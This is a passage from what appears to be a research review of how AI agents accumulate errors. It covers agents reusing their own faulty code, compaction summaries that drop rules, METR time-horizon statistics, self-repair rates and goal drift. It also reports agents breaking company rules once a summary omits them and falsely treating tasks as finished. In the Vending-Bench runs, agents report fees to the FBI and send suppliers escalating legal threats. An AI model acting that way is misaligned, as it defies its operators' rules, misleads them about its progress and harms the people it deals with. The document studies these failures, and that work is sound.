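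The researchers also chose the states and made the edits, so the effects don't show how often such mismatches arise. Of the 1,074 unedited AgentCE-Bench runs declared done, 393 had a confirmed wrong value, which suggests that an agent is often wrong to believe it has finished. The unedited AppWorld runs had no false success messages, so these are probably rare unless a tool is faulty.

### Coding agents that build on their own code

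Starting each task in a new conversation on the same repository clears a coding agent's record but keeps its changes to the world. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) does this as agents extend their own programs over several rounds. It notes that replacing the agent's code with a reference solution between rounds would break the causal link from early decisions to later problems. Comparing the two setups therefore measures the harm done by the code the agent left behind.

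Pan, Zhang and colleagues made this comparison in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), using 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects. Five coding systems, each with two different models, attempted each task after the first once from the developers' code and once from their own. Their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). On the first task of each sequence, where both versions start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the drop.

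In one sequence, an agent had to add a function that reads a software patch from a string. Its code lost the line endings when it split the string into lines, so it failed the hidden tests. The next task was to let another part of the library accept strings. The agent solved this when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it reused its faulty line-splitting and failed again. The earlier conversation was no longer available to copy from, but an agent that reads its old file brings the mistake back into its context. Clearing the transcript therefore doesn't necessarily stop an agent from copying its own mistakes.

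Pan and colleagues then separated the cases by whether the agent's starting code passed the tests of all the earlier tasks. In the 68% of cases where it didn't, agents solved the new task 7.6 percentage points less often than when they started from the developers' code. In the remaining cases there was no clear difference (1.4 points, with an interval that includes zero), so the harm came from unrepaired failures and not from agent-written code as such. In 28% of these failures, the work was missing because the agent had made no valid change. But a gap of 4.4 points remained when the inherited code ran but gave wrong results.

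None of this shows whether the old conversation does additional harm, which Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested directly in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They built sequences of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. Whenever an agent submitted work that failed hidden tests, they gave it the next request in the same conversation without mentioning the failure. Three models also attempted the same requests starting from the developers' code. The table shows how often they failed the new request's own tests, excluding failures inherited from earlier work.

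| Model | From the developers' code | From its own faulty code | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% | 8.7 (−2.2 to 20.4) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% | 15.0 (5.7 to 24.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% | 19.4 (12.4 to 27.2) |

Here the agents faced their own natural errors in both the record and the world. Cuadron and Gupta cleared the record by making the next request in a new conversation, with the same faulty repository. Among the three models they tried this with, the failure rate barely changed for Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 and rose by 4.1 points for Claude Fable 5. So for these coding tasks, the state of the repository seems to matter much more than the visible history of how it got that way.

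A short message from outside did help. Five models fixed between 29% and 45% of their failures when they were told only that verification had failed and given one round for repairs. After a successful repair, they failed the next request in 3 to 12% of cases, compared with 23 to 31% when the fault remained. Easily repaired faults may tend to come before easier requests, so this comparison probably overstates the benefit of a repair. The result is still better than in AgentCE-Bench, where merely pointing out the error had no clear effect. The difference may be due to the separate repair round, in which the coding agents had nothing else to do.

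Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) reached a partly contrary result in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* Agent-written code may be a worse starting point than human code even when it passes its tests. They removed the bodies of existing functions, had an agent write them again, and kept only versions that passed the existing tests. An agent then worked on the same follow-up issue, starting from either the agent-written or the human code. It did worse with the agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points.

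These models, which included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, were older, each condition ran only once, and some of the groups were very small. Cuadron and Gupta found an average disadvantage of only 1 point for agent code that had passed their hidden tests, though it was 3 to 4 points for three of their eleven models. The results also conflict less than they seem to, because code can pass tests and still have faults. Patel and colleagues found that changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were among the best predictors of later failure, and tests can easily miss such changes.

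Pan and colleagues describe an agent that made a scheduling library work under Python 3 by changing only the lines that needed it at the time, whereas the developers had defined the missing names for the whole file. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. The developers later added code that relied on those definitions, and 8 of 10 tests then failed on the agent's version.

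### What summaries leave out and add

When an agent's history grows too long, the software that runs the agent usually compacts it by replacing older turns with a summary. Files and databases stay the same, so compaction changes only the record. If the agent's own model writes the summary, compaction is also a form of self-induced shift, because the model's output becomes part of its later input.

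*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents keep following rules they received early in a session, such as a ban on sending email outside the company. After a series of harmless tasks, the agent received a request that would break the rule. Seven models never broke it when they could see the full history. After one compaction of the history, they broke it in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received the rule. The effect was much larger for arbitrary company policies (50 percentage points) than for rules against actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database (6 points).

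The missing rule caused the violations, not the shorter context. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. It did so in 60% of runs with a summary that omitted the rule, and the rate fell back to zero when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's, so a model that seems to follow rules reliably may just write summaries that keep them.

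Violations rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds. Copying the rule word for word into the context after every compaction reduced them to zero and added about 47 tokens. Chen's summaries were very short, however, and violations fell from 28% to 7% as the limit rose from 15 to 300 words. Chen also inspected the agents' tool calls without carrying them out, so the experiment shows the effect of a missing rule but not how an agent handles the consequences of breaking one.

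Summaries can also add things that nobody has established. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that most call for decisions and next steps. The summariser therefore writes a plan, which the agent later can't distinguish from facts the environment confirmed. This resembles self-delusion, in which a guess in the record looks the same as knowledge. The paper's remedy is to check each summary entry against the original history before the agent sees it.

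*CompAct-Bench* (2026) compacts the context partway through runs that had originally succeeded, and then lets the agent try to finish. In some tasks, progress exists only in the context, while in others it is stored in a repository or workspace. This difference explains some but not all of the failures, because the summaries distorted the state of the task as well as leaving parts out.

One such distortion concerns whether the task is finished. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) held the environment fixed at the last decision of a run and compared agents given a summary, the full history, or a history cut to the summary's length. Agents given the summary were more likely to keep acting when they should have stopped. In a real environment, an extra action can do damage, as with the duplicate database rows in AppWorld.

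### Clearing, summarising and rolling back

Whether clearing the history helps depends on where the error is. Cutting off old turns worked well in the running-sum experiment, where the mistakes existed only in the text. If a mistake has also changed a file, clearing the history may remove the only sign that the file needs attention. It is safer to inspect and repair the file first. The remaining record should include anything still broken or unverified, because a step wrongly marked as complete can be worse than a visible error.

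A summary can keep standing rules word for word, but it needs to label plans as plans. For the current state of a file or database, the agent can check directly instead of relying on a description. For example, an agent that reruns its tests after a compaction doesn't have to trust the summary's account of which ones passed. Rerunning them wouldn't catch Cuadron and Gupta's hidden failures, though, because those were by definition failures that the agents' own tests had missed.

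Rolling back returns the record and the world to the same earlier checkpoint. This removes the consequence together with its description, so it avoids the mismatches that did harm in AppWorld. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be rolled back. The agent may also well repeat its mistake after a rollback, because the same policy faces the same situation. Gumaan's small models often did this when they no longer had a record of the failed attempt. Adding a brief description of the failure after the rollback could prevent this without restoring the damage. Pakhomov and colleagues tested single edits, not complete rollback or compaction systems, but engineers could use the same frozen states to compare such systems by how many tasks the agent goes on to complete.

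## What success rates on longer tasks can and cannot show

Frozen states and edited histories show what an error can do in a few environments that researchers chose. Benchmarks offer much more data, with tens of thousands of unedited runs on tasks that take people from a second to more than a day. If an agent's mistakes compound, it should become more likely to fail as a task goes on. Analysts have looked for this pattern in one well-known data set and reached opposite conclusions. The main difficulty is that success rates on tasks of different lengths don't show what happens within any one task.

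### The time horizon

The data come from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. The shortest take a second or so, and an eight-hour one asks for a large speed-up of a program that tests trading strategies. Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. To these results Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

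P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs for the task and β sets how steeply success falls with length. The agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, its 50% time horizon. With h = 60 minutes and β = 0.8, for example, it succeeds on 75% of 15-minute tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter.

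A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. Mistakes add steps, so the agent's own step count is a flawed measure of task length, although it would seem more natural for studying compounding error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Failure would then rise with the number of steps even if length did no harm. Human time doesn't depend on what the agent does, but it is only loosely related to how many decisions the agent has to make.

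### From a half-life to a falling hazard

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, treated METR's data as survival data, like a record of how long patients live. Ord proposed that the hazard, which is the chance of failing in the next minute of human time given no failure so far, is constant. If so, the success rate on a task that takes humans t minutes is 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon and acts as a half-life. This is the constant-error formula with human minutes in place of steps.

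On this model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, and the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

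If errors compound, the hazard should rise instead, provided the agent can survive its first mistake. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at each step of failing for good and a 2% chance of making a smaller mistake, which raises its chance of failing for good to 5% at every later step. Among the runs that haven't failed, the hazard starts at 1%, reaches about 2.6% after 50 steps and levels off at 3%.

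Hamilton (2026) allowed the hazard to change by fitting a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis:

P(success) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the time scale, and k determines whether the hazard stays constant (k = 1), rises (k > 1) or falls (k < 1). Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for the human professionals. At k = 0.6, the hazard drops by about 24% each time the length doubles. Hamilton concluded that models improve as a task goes on, rather than accumulating errors and getting worse.

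In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because the Weibull shape parameter k was below 1 for every model, which implies that the hazard rate falls during a task. If that is right, it would be strong evidence against compounding error on METR's tasks. But Hamilton had warned that the time a task takes humans is nearly inseparable from its difficulty in these data. The Weibull curve also fitted no better overall than METR's, with each fitting better for seven models.

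### How different tasks imitate a falling hazard

Ord had already mentioned, in a footnote to his first paper, that averaging over easy and hard tasks could make a constant hazard appear to fall. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 0.10 per minute and the other half have a constant hazard of 0.01. The table shows the results for tasks of different lengths.

| Task length (minutes) | Success, harder half | Success, easier half | Overall success | Apparent hazard per minute |
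|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.055 |
| 10 | 37% | 90% | 64% | 0.036 |
| 20 | 14% | 82% | 48% | 0.023 |
| 40 | 2% | 67% | 34% | 0.012 |

The apparent hazard falls by more than half in the first 20 minutes, although no task becomes safer. At first, most failures occur on the harder tasks. By 40 minutes the agent hardly ever succeeds on those, so almost all the remaining successes are on the easier tasks. An analyst who saw only the overall success rates would conclude that the agent gets more reliable as it works.

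Pooling tasks of different difficulty can also hide a hazard that rises within every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this for curves of METR's type. Zhao assumes that every task's hazard follows a Weibull curve with the same k, but lets difficulty vary between tasks in any way. A METR curve with slope β can then result from any k of at least β, and the k of a Weibull curve fitted to the pooled results is likewise only a lower limit on the k within tasks. Hamilton's k values of 0.6 to 0.9 are therefore compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within tasks. In one of Zhao's simulations, the hazard within each task was constant (k = 1), but the Weibull fit to the pooled results gave k = 0.53.

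If the 80% horizon on a METR curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, β is at most 1, and the curve cannot rule out any of the three directions. The four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues reported is in this range. More tasks would make the curve more precise, but the ambiguity would remain even if we knew the curve exactly.

### What agreement between repeated runs adds

Repeated runs of the same task can reveal differences in difficulty that the curve leaves out. In the example above, the agent succeeds on 48% of 20-minute tasks. If all these tasks were equally hard, two runs of the same task would both succeed 23% of the time. The actual figure is 34% because successes are concentrated on the easier half.

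It is no accident that the success rate for single runs at 40 minutes is also 34%. With a constant hazard, two runs of 20 minutes carry the same total risk as one run of 40 minutes. If the hazard rises, the second half of a 40-minute run is more dangerous than the first, so the long run carries more risk than the two short ones. The success rate for pairs at 20 minutes then matches the single-run rate at some length below 40. Zhao's formula for this is

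P(both runs succeed at length t) = P(one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) · t)

The factor 2^(1/k) is 2 for a constant hazard (k = 1), 1.41 for k = 2, and 4 for k = 0.5. An estimate of 1/k below one indicates a rising hazard. Zhao also proves, without assuming a Weibull curve, that the factor is at least 2 if the average hazard up to each point never increases with length.

Strong agreement between runs can be evidence of a rising hazard. It means that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, which by itself would make the overall curve very flat. If the actual curve is steeper than that, the risk within each task must grow quickly with length.

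In METR's tests, a model's repeated runs on the same task usually have the same result. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases. About 60% would be expected if results depended only on the model and the task's length.

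### The results on METR's data

Zhao applied the method to both of METR's public data releases, which have 170 and 228 tasks. They share 155 tasks, so the second release isn't an independent replication. "Frontier" models here are those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. Runs that METR launched together might agree for irrelevant reasons, such as a shared server fault, and that agreement would falsely suggest a rising hazard. Zhao therefore repeated the comparison using only runs from different batches. The table shows how many of the frontier models with enough data had a 95% interval for 1/k entirely below one.

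| Runs compared | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| All pairs, only tasks timed with people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| All pairs, only tasks with estimated times | too few data | 0 of 6 |

For GPT-5 in the first release, the estimate from different batches was 0.30 (interval 0.12 to 0.54). This means two runs of a one-hour task were about as likely to both succeed as one run of a 74-minute task. With a constant hazard, the single task would be 120 minutes long. Even without the repeated runs, the curves for GPT-5 and o3 in that release were steep enough to suggest a rising hazard, though Zhao gives no interval for the steepness.

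No model's interval lay entirely above one in any of the formal analyses, so repeated runs provide no support for the falling hazard that Hamilton and Ord inferred. Some models could still have a falling hazard, since many of the intervals are wide. The analysis also tests each model separately, without correcting for the number of tests. It includes models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which several newer models have since overtaken. Extending it will be difficult because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

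### The assumptions behind a rising hazard

Zhao's conclusion depends on conditions that METR's data can't confirm:

- Runs of the same task, or at least runs from different batches, are independent once we take the task's difficulty into account.
- Difficulty varies among long tasks in the same way as among short ones.
- METR's curve has the right shape.
- The choice of which tasks to run again doesn't distort the comparison, and neither does the mixture of task types at each length.
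- A task that takes a person an hour behaves like the first hour of a longer task.

Zhao tried to check the first condition by comparing pairs of runs within a batch to pairs from different batches. For frontier models in the first release, a leftover correlation of 0.57 to 0.77 between runs would be enough to bring the estimates back to a constant hazard. Zhao couldn't rule this out, because the data were consistent with an excess correlation of up to 0.82 within batches. Using different batches removes the problem only if nothing else links those runs.

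The shape of the curve is also doubtful. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve that predicted results on unseen tasks better. It shows difficulty for AI hardly rising between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbing steadily. Read as a survival curve, this would mean that agents almost never fail between the second and the thirtieth minute of a task. It is much more likely that METR's 30-minute tasks aren't much harder for AI than its 2-minute ones. The flat stretch probably doesn't explain Zhao's result by itself, since nine of ten frontier models in the second release still had intervals below one after Zhao dropped all tasks under 8 minutes.

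The result depends most on how METR obtained the human times. In the second release, experts estimated the times for 29% of tasks. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, and that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of three. Ordinary random error in these times would raise 1/k, which would hide a rising hazard rather than create the appearance of one.

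Mixing timed tasks with tasks whose times are estimated is a bigger concern. METR (2026) acknowledges in a separate note on the limits of time horizons that most of its longer tasks have no human baseline, so the short end of the curve comes mainly from timed tasks and the long end mainly from estimated ones. Across all models in the second release, the median 1/k was 0.66 for all tasks, 0.78 for timed tasks and 0.98 for estimated tasks. The last figure covers fewer models, so the three aren't strictly comparable. Still, the combined figure is lower than either of the separate ones, which suggests that the mixture itself may produce some of the apparent rise in hazard. Removing the estimated tasks also removes many of the long ones, which widens the intervals and makes a rising hazard harder to detect. Zhao didn't make this split for the strongest result, the different-batch comparison in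 the first release.

### When difficulty grows faster than human time

Even if all the statistical conditions hold, the last condition on the list is hard to accept. METR chooses tasks that don't split easily into independent parts, and it would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. An eight-hour task therefore differs from a one-hour task in more than length, and it may need a better design or a more inventive approach from the start.

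Without that condition, k > 1 means only that a task's risk of failure grows more than proportionally with the time the task takes a person. This could happen because errors compound, or because tasks that take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for an agent. Zhao accepts that METR's data fit both explanations and can't be used to choose between them.

*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a post based partly on experience at METR, lists several possible causes of the second. Long tasks may need more judgement, more specialised knowledge, or better planning of time and computing resources. Models may also fail at random at each step, or be affected by distribution shift or self-conditioning. The post describes lack of specialised knowledge as an unlikely explanation for METR's tasks, because current models know the relevant fields well. It also gives reasons to doubt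 simple versions of the explanations based on random failures and self-conditioning, one of which is the falling pooled hazard. Zhao showed that the pooled hazard can fall whatever happens within tasks, so its fall is no longer a good reason to doubt them.

### Do long tasks fail more often than independent errors predict?

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, looked for compounding error more directly. They gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in code editing, web research and document processing. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would take: short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30 minutes), long (30 minutes to two hours) and very long (more than two hours). The study comprised 23,392 runs, with three attempts per task and two versions of the agent software. With the simpler software, the average success rate was 76% on short tasks, 60% on medium ones, 51% on long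 ones and 52% on very long ones.

Khanal and colleagues compared these rates with those expected if errors were independent, medium tasks had twice as many steps as short ones, and long tasks had four times as many. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so its expected rate on long tasks was 0.758⁴ = 33%, but its actual rate was 22%. Mistral Nemo's expected rate on medium tasks was 29%, but its actual rate was 12%. The researchers concluded that success declines faster than it would if errors were independent, because an agent that has made one mistake tends to persist in it.

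The same calculation for all ten models gives much weaker support. On medium tasks, six models did worse than predicted, one of them by less than a percentage point. On long tasks, only two did, Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air. Compounding error should make the shortfall grow as tasks get longer, but here the shortfall mostly disappeared. Mistral Nemo succeeded on 12% of long tasks, compared with a predicted 8%.

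The factors of two and four are also assumptions. Measured in human time, every long task is at least six times as long as any short one. With a factor of six instead of four, none of the ten models falls short. The number of agent steps might be a better measure of length, but it varies by subject. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task of 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a programming task of that length needs 15 to 25.

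Differences in difficulty between the groups can explain the shortfalls, but differences within a group can't, because they would make success on longer tasks higher than the formula predicts, as in the example with two hazards. The short programming tasks include fixing a bug in a single function, while the long ones include adding a login system to several parts of a program. On a score that gives credit for partly finished work, programming fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. This suggests that the time a task takes a human isn't what makes it hard for these agents. The contrast could mean that errors build up over the extra steps in programming, or that the longer programming tasks are simply harder.

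Khanal and colleagues offer early failures as further evidence of linked errors. GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% on very long ones. For DeepSeek V3, the share rose from 2% to 11%. These figures are arguably better evidence against linked errors. An agent that fails at the first and usually simplest subtask has had less opportunity to build on its own mistakes, so the task may have been too hard from the start.

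The experiment's limits may also have lowered the success rate on longer tasks. Each run had a budget of 120,000 input tokens, which a long task is more likely to exhaust. The software also stopped any agent that made the same tool call three times within six steps, so an agent stuck in a loop had little chance to recover.

### An experiment that could decide

To separate compounding error from difficulty, researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths. Zhao suggests using nested parts of one task, with repeated runs and inserted errors. For example, a 16-step database migration could be tested after steps 4, 8 and 16. Every agent would receive the full instructions, because an agent that expected to stop after step 4 might plan differently. If 90% of runs are correct after step 4, a constant hazard implies 81% after step 8 and 66% after step 16. A figure below 66% at step 16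 would mean that the risk rose within the task, and differences between tasks couldn't explain the rise.

The later steps might still be harder than the earlier ones. To test this, a control group of agents could start at step 9 with a correct database and a correct record of the first eight steps. If they fail as often as agents that completed the first eight steps themselves, the later steps are hard even from a correct start. If they fail less often, something the other agents did in the first eight steps is causing some of their later failures. This resembles the comparison in which coding agents started from either the developers' code or their own.

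Inserting errors would then help show what causes the harm. At step 4, researchers could insert the same mistake into the record, the database or both, and leave other runs untouched. They would need to count new mistakes separately from consequences of the inserted one, and record how often the agent repairs the damage. The running-sum and ledger experiments had several of these features, but no files or databases that an agent could damage.

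Such an experiment would need about 200 independent runs per condition on each task to tell a 10% failure rate from a 20% one. It would also need many different tasks, because recoverability varies between them.

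## What recorded runs show about drift and recovery

Logs of ordinary agent runs contain large numbers of mistakes that the agents made themselves, unlike experiments in which researchers insert the errors. Researchers can use these logs to see how often an agent repairs a mistake and what it does next, but they have to infer what caused a later failure.

### Errors that agents repair themselves

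In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) present ReInBench, a collection of 1,259 agent runs containing 1,403 marked errors. An error is any wrong state that could lead to failure, such as a misread instruction, an incorrect tool call or a loop that makes no progress. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers then checked every annotation by hand. The agents repaired 725 of the errors, or 52%, without outside help. In one run, an agent looking up flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognised the problem one step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that.

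| Tasks | Model | Runs | Errors | Repaired by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 45.6% |
| Computer use | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 65.9% |
| Computer use | Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 60.9% |
| Web | GPT-5 | 273 | 201 | 32.8% |

The three computer-use models together repaired 54.8% of their errors, compared with 32.8% on web tasks. GPT-5 produced all of the web runs and none of the computer-use runs, so the gap could come from the model, its software or the tasks. The web logs also lack screenshots, which makes some repairs harder to confirm.

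Comparing the computer-use models is fairer because they attempted largely the same tasks. On tasks where all three made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4%, Kimi K2.5 52.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 43.8%. But a higher repair rate doesn't necessarily make an agent more reliable, because the number of errors matters too. Based on the table, Kimi K2.5 left 0.31 errors per run unrepaired, slightly fewer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.35) and far fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1.05).

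The median repair took two steps on computer-use tasks and three on web tasks, although the slowest took 78 and 48 steps respectively. Agents typically recognised an error after about one step, but the time they then took to correct it varied much more. These figures cover only the errors that agents repaired, so they don't mean that an agent has an even chance of fixing a new error within two steps. An error counts as unrepaired if the run ends before the agent fixes it, and agents have little time to fix errors made late in a run.

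Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks on which they repaired every marked error, 18.0% of those on which they repaired some, and 20.6% of those on which they repaired none. One unrepaired error is often enough to fail a task, which would explain why partial repair seems to bring no benefit. The groups also differ in number of errors, since a partly repaired run must have at least two and an unrepaired run may have only one. Both repair and success are probably more likely on easy tasks, so the gap of about 40 points between full repair and the other two groups overstates the effect of repair.

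### Learning from a repair, or selection

Duan and colleagues examined 613 pairs of errors, each from a single run in which the agent had repaired the earlier error before the later one began. The agent also repaired the later error in 76.0% of pairs when both errors were of the same type, but in 47.5% when the types differed. When it repaired both, the later repair took no more steps than the earlier one in 79.4% of same-type pairs and 52.5% of mixed-type pairs. Duan and colleagues also use ReInBench to train ReCoF, a predictor of self-recovery.

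Recorded runs suggest that agents reuse what they learned from repairing an earlier error. This would work against compounding error, because a mistake would leave the agent better prepared for the next one. But the evidence comes from pairs of errors in which the agent repaired the first, so it favours types of error that are easy to repair.

Suppose that wrong clicks and wrong file paths are equally common, and that an agent repairs 90% of wrong clicks and 30% of wrong paths, however often it has made them before. Three quarters of the errors it repairs are then wrong clicks. If a later error is of the same type as a repaired one, the chance of repair is

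0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.3 = 75%

and if it is of the other type, the chance is

0.75 · 0.3 + 0.25 · 0.9 = 45%

These figures are close to the real ones, even though the invented agent learns nothing. Its 45% is also well below its overall repair rate of 60%, even though none of its errors makes another harder to repair. The 47.5% in ReInBench is therefore not evidence that earlier errors damaged later work.

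The way Duan and colleagues counted pairs may add to the difference. They paired each repaired error with every later one, so a run with five repaired errors of one type contributes ten successful pairs. The speed comparison also counts ties, which are likely to be common when most repairs take only a few steps. A better test of learning would compare repeated errors with first errors of the same type, made by the same model on the same task. If the agent repaired the repeated errors more often, the selection of easy error types couldn't explain the difference.

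### Goal drift

An agent can also drift without doing anything an annotator would mark as an error. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 manage a simulated stock portfolio. They used the system prompt (an agent's standing instructions) to assign each agent a goal, either maximising profits or minimising carbon emissions. Each stock served one goal at the expense of the other, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was following. The main drift score is the drop in the share of the budget spent on stocks that serve the assigned goal, compared with a run without competing goals. If the share is 80% in that run and 60% when goals compete, the score is 0.2.

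In one set of tests, agents received emails and news articles over 30 simulated quarters that argued for the opposite of their assigned goal. With a plain prompt, drift scores reached 0.25 to 0.37 when the assigned goal was to cut emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Telling the agents to ignore the competing goal removed most of this drift. These tests aren't a clean example of self-induced shift, because the pressure came from the emails and articles rather than from the agents' own actions.

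In another set of tests, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, and then return to that goal. By that point, its record contained between 2 and 64 quarters of its own profit-seeking trades, and its portfolio was full of high-emission stocks. The longest runs exceeded 100,000 tokens. Drift generally grew with the length of the profit phase, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. But after 64 quarters and under outside pressure, it failed to sell many of the high-emission stocks it already held, scoring 0.72 on a separate measure of such inaction.

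Arike and colleagues changed the history in several ways to find the cause:

- They replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance from the original instructions explains little.
- They replaced the agent's earlier replies and tool calls with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that the agents were continuing the pattern in their context.
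- They had GPT-4o mini continue Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs and the reverse. GPT-4o mini drifted less than on its own runs and Claude drifted more, but most of the differences weren't statistically significant.
- They emptied the context after the profit phase and left the portfolio unchanged. Drift no longer increased with the length of that phase.

The researchers conclude that pattern-matching is the main cause, though they call the random-string test "only suggestive evidence". An agent that copies random strings can't call its trading tools, so its high score reflects a breakdown more than a change of goal.

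Emptying the context is more informative because it changes the record but not the world, which points to the record as the source of the trend. In Cuadron and Gupta's coding tests, a new conversation hardly helped, probably because the faults were hidden in the repository. A trading agent, by contrast, can list its stocks and sell them. Goal drift also differs from self-conditioning because the earlier trades were correct when the agent made them. A record without errors can therefore still mislead an agent once the right action changes.

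Some of the drift may come from the agent's trained values rather than its history. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) builds on a preliminary finding by Arike and colleagues that agents drift more readily from goals that conflict with their trained values, and examines whether this is also true of coding agents. Trained values might explain why agents in the stock simulation gave up profit more easily than emissions cuts, but the persuasive messages also differed between the two versions of the simulation.

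### Newer models in the same simulation

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under outside pressure alone, these models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. The researchers then had them take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini without reasoning continued the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to achieve it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

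When the new models took over after a 32-quarter temporary phase, most invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old stocks. Unclear instructions could be the cause. Stating explicitly that the budget included existing holdings made GPT-5-mini, which had struggled before, follow the goal consistently, but it helped most other models little or not at all. The new models also inherited both GPT-4o mini's messages and its portfolio, so these runs don't separate the effect of the messages from the effect of the portfolio.

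Menon and colleagues also tested models on their own histories. After a model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers replaced its system prompt with one that called for lower emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while Claude with reasoning and the GPT and Gemini models usually switched. Although the researchers imposed the new goal, a model's own earlier behaviour may have kept it from adapting. The effect depends strongly on the task, since nearly all the models recovered after taking over a drifting run in a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to order a queue of patients.

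### Vending-Bench and the misread delivery

The best-known logs of agents breaking down come from a simulated vending-machine business. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and tools for ordering and restocking, and charged it $2 a day. The agent saw the latest 30,000 tokens of its history and could save notes. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with $2,218 on average, more than the $844 of the one person who tried the task, but it sold nothing in its worst run.

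Many failures began when an agent read the expected delivery date in a supplier's email and assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived. They could still arrive later that day, so the agent got an error when it tried to restock. Waiting for the delivery notice would have solved the problem, but the agents tried to fix something else.

In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent wrote to an executive team about a system failure and declared the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. It had lost $24 of its $500. The worst run of o3-mini began with the same misunderstanding. The agent later typed its tool calls as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so none of them worked. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods came, and then sent the supplier legal threats with deadlines that shrank from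 30 days to one second.

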